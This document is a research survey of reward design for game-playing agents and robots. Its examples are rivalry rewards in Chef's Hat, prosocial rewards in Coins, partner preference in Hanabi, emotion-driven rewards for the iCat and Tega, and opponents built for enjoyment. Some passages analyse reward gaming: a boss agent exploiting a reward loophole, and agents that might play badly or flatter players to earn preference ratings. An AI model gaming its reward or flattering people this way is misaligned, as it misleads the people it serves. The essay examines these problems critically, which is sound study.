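Barros proposed giving the agents a body, gestures or emotional expressions, and some evidence suggests this could change impressions. Banck, Ganal and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Card Playing Robot*, studied older adults playing cards with an artificial partner. The partner seemed more competent when it communicated more socially, and a physical robot gave people a stronger sense of social presence.

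Adding social signals would make a rivalry reward harder to test, though. If designers write taunts only for the rewarded agent, people may see it as a rival because of the taunts. To avoid this, all the agents would need the same remarks and gestures, and each would have to learn when to use them. Any difference in how they used them could then come from the reward.

### Separating rivalry from skill

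A better experiment would compare agents that are equally strong against people. The main experiment showed that equal strength in simulation is not enough. Researchers could save several versions of each agent during training, have people play them in a pilot study, and choose versions that earn about the same number of points. Making the stronger agent play some random moves would be easier, but people in the exploratory study seemed to notice random play, so this might also change their impression of the agent. The agents should also stop learning before the experiment starts, or one of them could pull ahead again.

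A strong agent with no rivalry reward would help show how much skill matters by itself. One simple candidate is Larger Value, a fixed rule that discards the highest-value cards first. Pereira, Fernandes and Barros (2025), in *I am the upgrade*, tested agents over sets of 100 matches, with random agents in the remaining seats. An agent built on the language model Llama-3-8B beat a Deep Q-Learning agent by 292 points to 146 and a Proximal Policy Optimization agent by 283 to 187, but about tied with Larger Value, 245 to 247. If people saw Larger Value as more of a rival than the weaker agents, with or without the reward, skill would be the likely reason.

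Each player should meet only one of the agents being compared, chosen at random, with the same two standard opponents in the other seats. Barros also suggested having people play with only one type of agent, to get a clearer measure of whether they wanted to play again. This design needs many more participants. The researchers would need about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 175 per group for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

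Afterwards, the researchers could ask players how much of a rival the agent was, from 0 to 10, as Kilduff and colleagues asked sportswriters about basketball teams. They could also test whether players would give something up to beat it, by letting each one choose before the last match between a bonus for coming first and a smaller one for finishing ahead of the agent. If the agents were equally strong, the chance of earning each bonus should be about the same in every group. If more people chose the smaller bonus when facing the rewarded agent, that would suggest they cared more about beating it. Playing ten games in a row, as people did in the 2021 test, would give a rivalry more time to develop.

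The condition missing from the 2020 plan, an agent trained to lower rivalry, would be useful here too. If the reward controls how players see the agent, they should rate this one lower on rivalry than an equally strong agent trained without a rivalry term. The two need to be equally strong because the first could otherwise lower its calculated rivalry score just by playing badly.

### Chef's Hat research since 2022

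The rivalry study appeared online in August 2022 and in a journal issue in 2023, according to the publication list on ChefsHatGym's *License* page. It appears to have no published replication as of December 2026.

Members of the original team have continued to work on how the agents play and how people see them. *Mullet's Gambit* (Triglia, Barros and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for explaining the strategies of learning agents and assessing their effect on opponents. *Shaping Perceptions*, an undated outline by Triglia, Rea and Sciutti, has the design closest to a follow-up. After two practice matches of ten rounds each, people would play Chef's Hat against a robot and two other agents, to show how an agent's behaviour and body affect how people see it. The outline covers perception in general, not just rivalry.

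In November 2026, a group at the University of Hamburg published *Reading the Table*, on getting a humanoid robot called NICO to recognise the cards in a physical game. They trained the vision system on simulated images and tested it on 100 real ones, and it missed an average of about 1.5 cards per image. The researchers want NICO to play against people eventually, but this work covers only card recognition.

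## Why players prefer agents they see as warm

In the Chef's Hat experiment, the agent trained with the rivalry reward was also the strongest player, so it was hard to tell what people were responding to. McKee and colleagues avoided that problem in Coins by varying an agent's aims and its skill separately. People preferred the agents that left their coins alone, and an agent's apparent intentions predicted their preference better than the points they earned with it. Apparent skill didn't make people like an agent more, and in two of the three studies they liked it slightly less when it seemed skilled.

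### Warmth and competence

Research on first impressions suggests that people judge a stranger mainly on warmth, meaning how well-intentioned the stranger seems towards them, and competence, meaning how able the stranger seems to act on those intentions. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) links warmth to whether the two sides' interests coincide, and competence to status and autonomy.

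Researchers usually measure warmth and competence with lists of adjectives. For example, *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* used words such as "friendly" and "sincere" for a robot's warmth, and "capable" and "efficient" for its competence. The Coins studies used just two adjectives for each.

Whether players welcome competence in an agent depends on how warm they think it is, because competence makes a friend more useful but an enemy more dangerous. Training an agent to score points mostly makes it more competent, so a designer who wants people to like the agent can't assume that more of this training will help.

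### The game and the four agents

In Coins, two players walk around a small room for a minute while coins in their two colours appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point. If the coin is in the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points, so the pair's total falls by 1. Each player gains in the short run by taking the nearest coin, whatever its colour, but both do better if each takes only coins of their own colour.

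The second and third studies added 2 points to every payoff, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A player who took a coin of their own colour now got 3 points and the other player got 2. A player who took one of the other's coins got 3 and the other got nothing. The pair still did best by sticking to their own colours, but a player whose coin was taken no longer lost points, only the chance to earn 3 from it.

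The selfish agents earned reward only for their own points, while the prosocial agents also earned reward for the other player's points. Each kind came in a steady version, which played as it had learned to, and an erratic version, which made a random move half the time. The random moves were added after training, so both versions of each kind had learned the same aims.

In training, the selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to take their colour into account. Their combined score stayed around zero, as expected if half the coins they collected added a point and half removed one. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone and ended up with a much higher combined score.

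### Rewarding an agent for another player's points

The reward uses an idea from psychology called social value orientation, which is how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. An angle θ represents this weight:

U = r_self × cos θ + r_other × sin θ

Here r_self is the agent's own points and r_other is the other player's. The selfish agents had θ = 0°, which makes U equal to their own points. The prosocial agents had θ = 45°, where the sine and cosine are both about 0.71, so they gave equal weight to both players' points.

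Under the original payoffs, a prosocial agent gets 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 for taking a coin of its own colour. For taking one of the other player's coins, it gets 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71. A selfish agent gets 1 in both cases.

This fits the general form of a task reward plus a weighted second term. Dividing the formula by cos θ doesn't change which behaviour is best, and it gives

r_self + tan θ × r_other

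The weight w is therefore 0 for the selfish agents and 1 for the prosocial ones. Stealing a coin gives an agent a reward of 1 − 2w, which is negative when w is above 0.5 (an angle above about 27°).

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this kind of reward with a different formula:

U = r_self − w × |θ − θ_observed|

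θ_observed is the angle whose tangent is the other players' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent loses reward when the actual split differs from its target. At 45° the target is an equal split, which isn't quite the same as goodwill. Suppose the agent earns 1 point. If the others earn 1 on average, there is no penalty, but if they earn 3, the observed angle is about 72° and the agent is penalised for their good fortune. Under the later formula, the agent gets 1.41 in the first case and 2.83 in the second.

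In the 2020 experiments, groups of five agents played two games in which selfish behaviour ruins a shared supply of apples. Populations of only 45° agents did little better than selfish ones. In one of the games, where some agents have to leave the orchard to clean a river, their average combined reward was about 1, compared with −10 for selfish agents and 564 for 90° agents. The 45° agents in Coins cooperated much better. The new formula may have helped, but cooperating is also easier in Coins, since an agent only has to leave some coins alone.

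### What players preferred

In the first two studies, each person played twelve one-minute rounds, met all four agents, and said after every second round which of the last two they preferred. In the third study, each person met only one agent and then chose whether to keep playing with it.

In the first study, players rated the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones, with averages of 2.52 and 0.75 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4. They also rated the steady agents more competent than the erratic ones (2.53 against 2.00). The other two studies found similar gaps.

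Changing the payoffs made almost no difference to how cold the selfish agents seemed. They averaged 0.79 for warmth in the second study, although stealing no longer took any points from the player. This suggests that people were reacting to the theft itself at least as much as to losing points.

The table shows how well these impressions predicted people's preferences. An odds ratio above 1 means that a higher rating went with a stronger preference for the agent, and one below 1 means that it went with a weaker preference. R² ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in preferences a set of predictors explains. Its exact definition differs in the third study, so R² values are best compared within a row.

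| Study | People | Outcome | Odds ratio, warmth | Odds ratio, competence | R², impressions | R², player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Stated preference | 2.23 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 99 | Stated preference | 2.63 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 301 | Choice to play again | 2.10 | No clear effect | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In the third study, each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that someone would play with the agent again. A person with a 50% chance of playing again would have a 68% chance if they rated the agent one point warmer.

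Impressions predicted preferences better than the player's score did in all three studies, but the comparison is slightly biased against the score. Players saw only the three most recent coin collections and had no running total, so they may have had only a vague idea of how many points they were earning with each agent.

The new payoffs also made the score a worse guide to how an agent had behaved. Suppose a selfish agent collects 20 coins, half of them in the player's colour, and a prosocial agent collects 10 coins, all in its own colour. Under the original payoffs, the player loses 20 points to the selfish agent and none to the prosocial one. Under the new payoffs, both agents give the player 20 points. The player still loses the chance to collect the 10 coins that the selfish agent took, but the gap in scores is smaller. This may be why the score predicted preferences much less well in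 the second study.

Comparing one opinion to another is also a problem because someone who enjoyed a round might rate the agent as warm and say they preferred it, without the first opinion causing the second. The choice to play again is better evidence because it affected how much money people earned.

### The choice to play again

Biologists and economists call this kind of measure partner choice. It stands in for people's decisions about whether to keep using real products. The participants rated the agent before they knew about the choice, so they couldn't have adjusted their ratings to justify it. However, the questions about warmth came just before the choice and may have made people think more about warmth than they otherwise would have.

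Warmth had a larger effect than the player's score on whether people chose to play with an agent again. When McKee and colleagues put both in the same model, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of playing again by 2.27, and the same increase in score multiplied them by 1.47. This suggests that people didn't come back to the prosocial agents only because they were easy to rob. Robbing an agent brings in points, so if that were the only reason, score should account for most of the effect. The result doesn't completely rule out exploitation, because players may have had a better sense of how much an agent let them take than of their total score.

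The evidence on competence is weaker here than in the first two studies. The main text describes competence as a significant predictor of the choice when the model includes score, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.44 for the same model, which is far from significant.

### Why competence counted against an agent

McKee and colleagues did not expect people to prefer agents that seemed less competent, and they left the explanation to future research. The most natural explanation is that a more competent selfish agent takes more of the player's coins. People preferred the erratic selfish agent to the steady one, and an agent that behaves erratically half the time presumably takes fewer coins. Samson and Zaleskiewicz similarly suggest that people may have associated competence with selfishness. Players in the first two studies did rate the selfish agents as somewhat more competent than the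 prosocial ones.

This can't easily explain the whole effect. Players were still less likely to prefer a more competent agent after McKee and colleagues accounted for its warmth and the player's score, with odds ratios of 0.85 and 0.80 per standard deviation of competence. Perhaps people also found a clumsy opponent less stressful, or enjoyed feeling like the better player. The studies did not test either idea.

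People also didn't seem to dislike competence itself. At the end of each study, they described the agents in their own words, and a program scored how positive those words were. In the second and third studies, people described more competent agents slightly more positively. Yet competence made them less likely to prefer an agent in the second study and had no clear effect on their choice in the third.

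### An impression with a basis in conduct

People saw the prosocial agents leave the other player's coins alone and concluded that the agents meant well. Training had not rewarded them for seeming warm. Because the impression came from the agents' behavior, a researcher can check it against the number of coins they stole.

Even so, players' impressions of warmth did not exactly match the agents' aims. In the first two studies, players saw the erratic agents as slightly warmer on average than the steady ones (1.73 against 1.55 in the first study), even though the random moves did not change what the agents had learned to pursue. A selfish agent that fails to steal some of the coins it is after can look more considerate than one that gets them all.

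A description alone can make a player seem warm before it does anything. Samson and Zaleskiewicz gave each of 400 Americans ten tokens and let them send some to another player. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could return any amount. Before deciding, participants read a short description of the other player as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. The description also included whether the player was a human or an AI and rated its skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10.

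People sent an average of 6.3 tokens to the AI partner and 3.5 to the AI opponent. They sent 6.3 to the human partner and 4.9 to the human opponent, so apparent selfishness reduced giving more when the other player was an AI. Stated skill had a much smaller effect, raising the average from 4.9 to 5.6 across humans and AI together. The stakes were tiny, since each token was worth a penny, and people had only a description of the other player to judge by. In a longer game, they could compare that description with what the player did.

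The two experiments suggest different ways to make an agent seem warm. A designer can reward the agent for helping the player and hope the player notices, as in Coins, or reward it for the player's warmth rating. The second approach might also produce a helpful agent, but it would equally reward an agent that earned the same rating just by introducing itself convincingly.

### Rewarding an agent for being preferred

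McKee and colleagues suggest that agents could be optimised for people's preferences, particularly where good performance is hard to define, but they did not train an agent this way. In a footnote they acknowledge the risk by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Rewarding an agent for people's stated preferences could teach it to play badly. This is a fairly direct inference from the study's results. The two selfish agents had learned the same aims, and people preferred the one that made random moves half the time. An agent that stayed selfish could therefore earn more of this reward by playing more clumsily.

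Training an agent to be preferred would probably teach it to leave the player's coins alone before it taught it to play badly. According to the odds ratios from the first study, the difference in warmth between the prosocial and selfish agents multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 4. The difference in competence between the steady and erratic agents changes those odds by a factor of only about 1.14, so playing badly would add little. Training would be more likely to produce bad play if the agent's task reward strongly favoured stealing, or if the agent were already as generous as the game allows.

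The measure used as the reward also matters. Competence had no clear effect on whether people chose to play with an agent again, so rewarding an agent for being chosen again would give it less reason to play badly. These choices would also be much slower to collect, because each person makes only one.

### When a good score doesn't make a good partner

In Coins, people had a reason to be wary of a skilled agent, since it might use its skill against them. That reason is absent in Hanabi, which is fully cooperative, yet experiments suggest that people often don't prefer the partner that helps them score the most.

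In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two bots. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer, while Other-Play had learned the game through a form of reinforcement learning designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The participants did not know which bot was which.

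The scores did not clearly differ, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt they understood it better and even thought it was the better player. The three people who reached 24 points with Other-Play, one short of a perfect game, all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

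Players' comments help explain this. Other-Play sometimes ignored hints, and one player complained that "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some agents trained by this method also use private signals, such as a colour hint that means the partner should discard a particular card. A human partner has little chance of working that out in three games. Experienced players disliked Other-Play much more than beginners did, probably because they had firmer expectations of what a sensible partner would do.

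With only two bots, the experiment couldn't show whether people disliked learned agents in general or just this one. In a larger experiment that Siu and colleagues published in 2025, people again rated Other-Play poorly, but some of the best-liked partners were also learned agents. These had been trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private signals by making an agent rely on what the cards and hints show.

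Obvious mistakes seemed to matter a lot. Players could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the partner had played, the partner had enough information to tell that the card couldn't be played. Siu and colleagues also estimate that a partner's teamwork rating, out of 35, was 9 points lower for each percentage point increase in how often it discarded a card known to be playable. That figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except a bot that moved at random made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

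An agent can avoid real mistakes without playing any worse, but some strong moves look like mistakes. Siu and colleagues mention the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later saw as the turning point. They suggest that designers who want people to like an AI teammate should train such moves out of it or explain them to the player beforehand. Training them out would also make the agent play worse for the sake of a better impression, and would probably do more harm to the play of agents that plan much further ahead than their partners. Explaining them would keep the agent's strength, but Hanabi's rules don't allow explanations during play.

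### Competence in a partner

More recent work suggests that competence can matter more than warmth when both players want the same thing. Attig and colleagues had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The students rated how cooperative each partner had been, from 1 to 6. The human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

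The students did not know during the games whether they were playing with a person, but they found out before filling in the questionnaires. This may have raised the human partners' ratings. It can't explain the larger gap between the two agents' ratings, unless the students were also told how each agent worked and disliked the idea of machine learning.

For all three partners, ratings of cooperativeness correlated more strongly with competence than with warmth. The correlations were 0.84 for competence and 0.55 for warmth with human partners, and 0.67 and 0.43 with the learned agent. This is probably partly because the questionnaire covered qualities, such as reliability, that are close to competence. The students also weren't asked which partner they would rather play with, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from Coins. But the difference makes sense, because Hanabi partners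 share a score and can't gain at each other's expense, so players have less reason to wonder about a partner's intentions and more reason to care whether the partner can play.

The students rated their own contribution to the team about the same whichever partner they had, at 4.5 with a human, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned agent. If a game goes badly because of a misunderstanding, players may put most of the blame on their partner. An agent rewarded for players' ratings of it would then be penalised for their mistakes as well as its own.

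A model of what players like in Coins could therefore make wrong predictions about Hanabi, where nobody benefits from a clumsy partner. Even within Hanabi, none of the measures that Siu and colleagues tested in 2025 predicted people's ratings very well, with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. They concluded that researchers are unlikely to find one general-purpose reward that makes agents good partners in less restricted settings.

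## Agents rewarded for the emotions of the player

In the Coins and Hanabi experiments, researchers asked players what they thought of an agent. A designer can also reward an agent for what the player feels during the game, usually by having software estimate the feeling from the player's face. Much of this work uses robots that play with children, and the results are modest. One robot seemed to keep children in a better mood than a version that didn't learn, but the comparison included only 18 children. Another robot's reward depended on children's mood, but the published evidence is mostly about what they thought of the robot. Researchers who build enjoyable opponents for video games often leave enjoyment out of the reward and ask players about it afterwards.

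### Feelings and opinions

A player's mood and their opinion of an agent often improve together, but not always. Someone may enjoy beating a weak opponent without respecting how it plays, or admire an opponent that makes them miserable. If the reward depends on mood, the agent gets credit for anything that cheers the player up, including a lucky win. Rewarding the agent for how warm the player rates it at least requires the player to think well of it.

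Researchers usually describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and often by engagement (how involved the person is). Software can estimate both many times a second without interrupting the game, while measuring opinions normally requires a questionnaire. Feelings are therefore convenient as a reward and opinions for judging the result, which may be why studies mix the two. For example, Bagheri, Roesler and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Empathy Framework for Social Robots*, used people's facial expressions to teach a humanoid robot called Pepper which empathic behaviour to use. They start from a finding about opinions, that people see empathic robots as friendlier and more caring, but the benefits they report from their experiment with 28 people are mostly feelings, such as comfort and enjoyment.

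Smiles are also a more useful reward in some activities than in others. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020), a survey, describes a robot that learned which mix of jokes, sounds and grimaces a person found funny. Its reward came from people's laughs and smiles after each punchline. For a joke-telling robot, a smile is very close to what the designer wants. In chess, a child may be absorbed in a difficult position without smiling, or may smile after noticing the opponent's blunder.

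### The iCat's reward

The iCat is a robot with a cat-like face, made by Philips. It has no arms, so when it played chess against children, it announced its moves and the child moved the pieces on an electronic board. In *Modelling Empathy in Social Robotic Companions*, Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2012) estimated how the child felt from visual signals (smiles and gaze direction) combined with information about the game, including who was winning and the position on the board.

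When the child seemed to be in a bad mood, the robot could respond in four ways. It could encourage the child, let them replay a move, offer help or deliberately play a bad move. According to Akalin and Loutfi, the reward for a response was the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a good mood:

r = p_after − p_before

If the probability rose from 0.35 to 0.60 after the robot offered help, the reward was 0.25. If it fell to 0.30 instead, the reward was −0.05.

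The robot chose among the responses with a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the most basic version, the program keeps an average reward for each response and, like the Chef's Hat agents in training, mostly picks the best one but sometimes tries another. Suppose encouragement has averaged 0.10 over four uses and then earns 0.25. Its new average is (4 × 0.10 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.13. The robot can learn that one child cheers up when encouraged and another when helped, but it has to try each response several times to find out, and a single game of chess doesn't offer many chances.

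This reward would have a problem even if the software read faces perfectly. The robot responded when a child seemed unhappy, and low moods tend to lift by themselves, so a useless response could still earn a positive reward. This does little harm if moods lift equally after all four responses, since the robot only needs to learn which is best. But if the robot happens to use one response mostly when children are unhappiest, that response could seem better than it is, because their moods have more room to recover.

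Another problem is that the estimate of the child's mood depends partly on the state of the game. A deliberately bad move improves the child's position, so it could raise the estimate even if the child's face doesn't change. The robot would then learn that bad moves cheer children up, partly because its designers had assumed that children feel better when they are winning.

The reward also does not count any fall in mood between responses. If an agent learned its chess moves from such a reward, it could get more reward by repeatedly putting a child in a hopeless position and then cheering them up than by keeping them content throughout. The iCat could not learn to do this because the reward affected only which of the four responses it chose.

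### What children said about the iCat

*Modelling Empathic Behaviour in a Robotic Game Companion for Children*, published in 2012 by Leite and other members of the team, divided 40 children into three groups. One group played against a robot that learned which response to use, another against a robot that picked its responses at random, and the third against a robot without the empathic behaviour.

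The children thought better of the robot when it behaved empathically. Children in the random group more often mentioned being nervous, which is the result closest to what the reward was meant to improve. But if the groups were roughly equal in size, each had only about 13 children, so two or three nervous children could account for the difference. One child wanted the robot to say what it really felt, which the reward would not encourage because it depended only on the child's mood.

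The random group separates the effect of learning from the effect of having supportive responses at all. If children like both empathic robots better than the neutral one, a designer could get most of the benefit by writing some kind remarks and skipping the reinforcement learning. The difference in nervousness suggests that the choice of response matters too. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment by another group that also suggests this. People watched a video of an actor playing a game with an iCat, and they trusted the robot less when its emotional reactions did not fit the situation.

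The 2014 paper also reports a longer study, in which 16 children aged eight or nine played against the iCat once a week for five weeks. Most of the ratings they gave in questionnaires after the first and last games were about the same. In an earlier study with a less empathic iCat, some ratings had fallen over five sessions. Leite and colleagues concluded that the empathic behaviour had helped keep children interested, but everyone in the new study played against the same version of the robot, and the two groups of children may have differed in other ways.

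Many of the ratings were also close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. All 16 children gave the highest possible answer to "I can count on iCat". On average, they gave "iCat cares about me" 2.75 out of 3, whereas a sample of American children had given their own peers 2.27. The American children were older, averaging 13. Leite and colleagues also warn that children tend to give answers that please adults.

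The software recorded information about the child's emotional state during each game. That record is the most direct evidence of whether the robot improved children's moods, but the published results come from questionnaires and interviews. A few questions were about the child's own experience, such as whether the game was fun, but many more were about the robot, including whether it noticed the child, understood them and gave good advice.

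### Losing on purpose

When the robot in the five-week study deliberately played badly to cheer up a losing child, the children didn't recognise it as help. In the final interview, six of them named particular moments in the games as the strangest thing the robot had said or done. One said, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" Children at this level often give away pieces by accident, and Leite and colleagues think they assumed the robot had done the same.

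The children also ranked four kinds of support. They liked praise most, then expressions of care, then advice, then practical help. Practical help included the bad moves, an offer to restart the exercise, and some jokes. The robot had only two jokes, and seven children named one of them as the strangest thing about the robot, so the low ranking doesn't only reflect what the children thought of deliberate losing.

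Leite and colleagues suggest that help from an opponent may take some of the credit away from a win, or that the robot's practical help wasn't useful enough. If the first explanation is right, deliberate losing works only when the child doesn't notice it. But a child who doesn't notice will think the robot is a worse player than it is. An agent that improves a player's mood this way can therefore lower the player's opinion of its competence.

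Praise avoids this problem because it can please the child and make the robot more likeable without changing the game. The researchers connect its popularity to earlier evidence that people think better of computers that flatter them. Rewarding a robot for children's opinions of it would therefore encourage it to praise them regardless of how well they played.

### Tega's reward

In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) based the robot's reward entirely on the child's facial expressions. The robot, Tega, is furry and about the size of a teddy bear. Children aged three to five played a tablet game with it, helping an animated toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught them Spanish words on the way, and Tega acted as a teammate.

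When a child finished a task or ran out of time, Tega chose one of seven reactions. Six combined a positive, neutral or negative mood with high or low energy. For example, it could act excited and praise the child's effort, or yawn and say it was tired. The seventh was to do nothing.

Commercial software estimated the child's valence, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. The reward was

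r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first part converts valence to the same 0–100 scale as engagement. If a child has a valence of 20, which converts to 60, and an engagement of 50, the reward is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54. A 20-point rise in valence would then add 4 to the reward, while the same rise in engagement would add 12.

This formula has no task reward, so the robot was not rewarded for how much Spanish the child learned. It had information about whether the child's last answer was right, but received no extra reward for a correct one. A later Tega study, which Akalin and Loutfi also describe, dropped valence and rewarded the robot for a combination of engagement and learning.

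### Did Tega make children happier?

The study ran in three preschool classrooms for two months. Of the 34 children who took part, 27 completed at least three sessions. Gordon and colleagues excluded nine of those because they were still learning English and did not follow the robot's instructions. That left nine children whose robot learned from them and nine whose robot kept its original policy.

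Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other one (p = 0.025). This 25-point difference amounts to 5 points out of 100 in the reward. Each change had a standard error of 6, so the rise could easily be chance, while the fall is clearer. There is therefore better evidence that the learning robot prevented a decline in mood than that it made children happier than at the start. Even the preventive effect is uncertain, because the two groups did not differ significantly in either the first session or the last.

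The original policy may have contributed to the problem. It mostly mirrored the child's mood, but tended to react negatively when the child gave a wrong answer or stopped paying attention. Children's valence dropped sharply after the robot acted sad, so repeated negative reactions could have gradually lowered it. The learning robot could learn to use those reactions less.

The robot that learned may also have been less repetitive. To learn which reactions worked, it chose them at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that. If the other robot always followed its original policy, the children who played with it probably saw less variety and may have got bored as a result. A third group with a robot that reacted at random, like the one in the iCat study, would help test this.

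There are other signs that the robot had not learned much. It had to make 168 estimates, one for the value of each of 7 reactions in each of 24 situations, from at most seven sessions of a few minutes each. The estimates were still changing at the end. They also differed greatly between children, which Gordon and colleagues took as evidence that the robot had adapted to each child. But unfinished learning from a small amount of noisy data would also have produced different estimates for each child. The robot never learned how to respond to a child who stayed unhappy, because no child stayed unhappy.

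Engagement counted three times as much as valence in the reward, but it hardly responded to what the robot did. When the team compared the ten seconds before and after each gesture, engagement changed significantly only after a yawn, when it fell while valence rose. For the other gestures, most of the reward came from a measure the robot had no clear way to influence, which slows learning.

After seeing this, the researchers predicted that personalisation would affect valence but not engagement, and tested valence. The choice was sensible, but the p-value is a little less convincing than if they had chosen valence before looking at the data.

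The same software supplied the reward and measured the improvement in valence. If it misclassified another expression as happiness, the robot could have learned to produce that expression, and the results would have looked just as good. The software also produced data only when it detected a face, so it may have missed periods when a bored child turned away. Observers who watched videos of the sessions without knowing which robot each child had could provide an independent check.

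The children learned some Spanish, especially the words that came up most often. But Gordon and colleagues report no difference in learning between the two groups, so the study doesn't show that happier children learned more.

### Matching the player's level

Designers of game opponents often assume that people enjoy playing against someone about as good as they are, so they can aim for an even match without measuring anyone's feelings. *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Jamieson and Upadhyay, 2022) does this by saving copies of an agent at different stages of training. The agents were trained on noughts and crosses, nine men's morris and mancala, with a reward that depended only on winning, losing or drawing. The early copies make more mistakes, so a beginner can play one of those and move on to a later one.

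Enjoyment partly motivated this method, but the reward didn't include it. The researchers compared agents in tournaments, which measure strength but not how much people like playing against each agent. An early copy may also make mistakes that a human beginner never would.

A designer could instead reward a single agent for keeping the game close. Suppose the first player to reach 9 points wins, and the reward is 1 for a win plus

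0.5 × (1 − |gap in points|/9)

The agent gets a reward of 1 for a 9–0 win, about 1.44 for a 9–8 win, and about 0.44 for an 8–9 loss. A strong agent would therefore learn to keep the score close and win at the end. Every game would count as exciting, but the player would always lose. The designer could fix this by rewarding the agent for winning about half of its games. The agent would then have to lose some games on purpose, which players might resent if they noticed, as the iCat's opponents might have.

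### Opponents built for enjoyment

In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the player's feelings to choose opponents in the fighting game Street Fighter II, but not to train them. They assumed that people enjoy opponents who match their skill, use advanced techniques and vary in style. Some agents earned extra reward for special moves, and others for keeping their distance or staying in the air. The team also trained a few deliberately weak agents, including one that mashes the buttons.

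A language model then picked each player's next opponent, based on records such as their win rate and on any comments they made after a match. A player who complained about a defensive opponent might face a different kind next time, but the defensive agent would not change.

Six people played five matches against opponents chosen by the language model and five against opponents chosen at random. On average, they enjoyed the matches against the model's choices more and found the difficulty more suitable, but they rated the variety of opponents about the same. Wang and colleagues did not run a significance test because the group was so small. Even if five of the six had preferred the model's choices, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

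*Making the boss smarter* (Erdész and Troll, 2025) also measured enjoyment only after training. The researchers trained two versions of the final enemy in a dungeon game. Agent A learned entirely by playing against earlier versions of itself, while Agent B began with 30,000 steps against human players. The reward covered winning, landing hits, varying attacks and retreating when low on health. It also favoured surviving with little health left, to make fights last longer. Some of these terms were guesses about what makes a fight interesting, but none depended on a player's reaction.

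Ten experienced players tried both agents and rated them out of 5:

| Rating | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming experience | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Frustration | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Unpredictability | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Realism | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Seven of the ten players chose Agent A as the better final enemy, although most of the ten thought Agent B had the better strategies (the paper gives this figure as both seven and nine). The two targets clearly diverged, since players respected Agent B more as a fighter but had a worse time against it.

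Agent B also had the higher Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. But each agent earned its rating against its own earlier versions, so the ratings don't directly show which agent was stronger. Six players criticised Agent B for overusing the black hole, an ability that stops the player from moving. Erdész and Troll think the agent had found a loophole in the reward, even though the reward was supposed to encourage variety.

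They propose limiting how often an agent can use an ability and using different penalties. These changes would deal with the black hole, but the designers would have to find and fix each new annoyance themselves. A reward based on players' frustration could cover annoyances that nobody had predicted, but training it would take far more than ten questionnaires. Making a rough choice between two finished agents is much easier, and ten people's opinions are enough for that.

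## Agents trained to seem human

Game designers often assume that people have more fun against an opponent that seems human, though there is only weak evidence that a human-like opponent makes a game more engaging. To build one, they have to decide whether the agent should play the way people do or convince people that it does. An agent can do either without the other. In one shooting game, two bots got higher humanness ratings than the average person they played with. In a strategy game, agents that came close to people's style of play seemed no more human to players than a scripted opponent.

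### Seeming human and playing like a human

An agent is human-like, or "believable", to the extent that people who play against it or watch it think it behaves like a person. Researchers can separately measure how closely its play matches human play statistically, for example by comparing how often it attacks with how often people do. This measure needs no judges, so it is much easier to use in training. But an agent that matches the statistics may still not seem human, because observers may pay attention to something the statistics leave out or have mistaken ideas about how people play.

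Human players also have no single style for an agent to copy. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes human-like behaviour as a mix of styles that partly conflict. If half of all players pass a tree on the left and half on the right, an agent that learned their average path would walk into the tree.

### The BotPrize

The BotPrize, which began in 2008, was the longest-running test of how human a bot can seem. It used Unreal Tournament 2004, a game in which players shoot each other in a three-dimensional arena. Bots played against one another and a roughly equal number of people. Everyone had an extra gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of tags received that were "human", and a bot needed more than 50% to win the grand prize.

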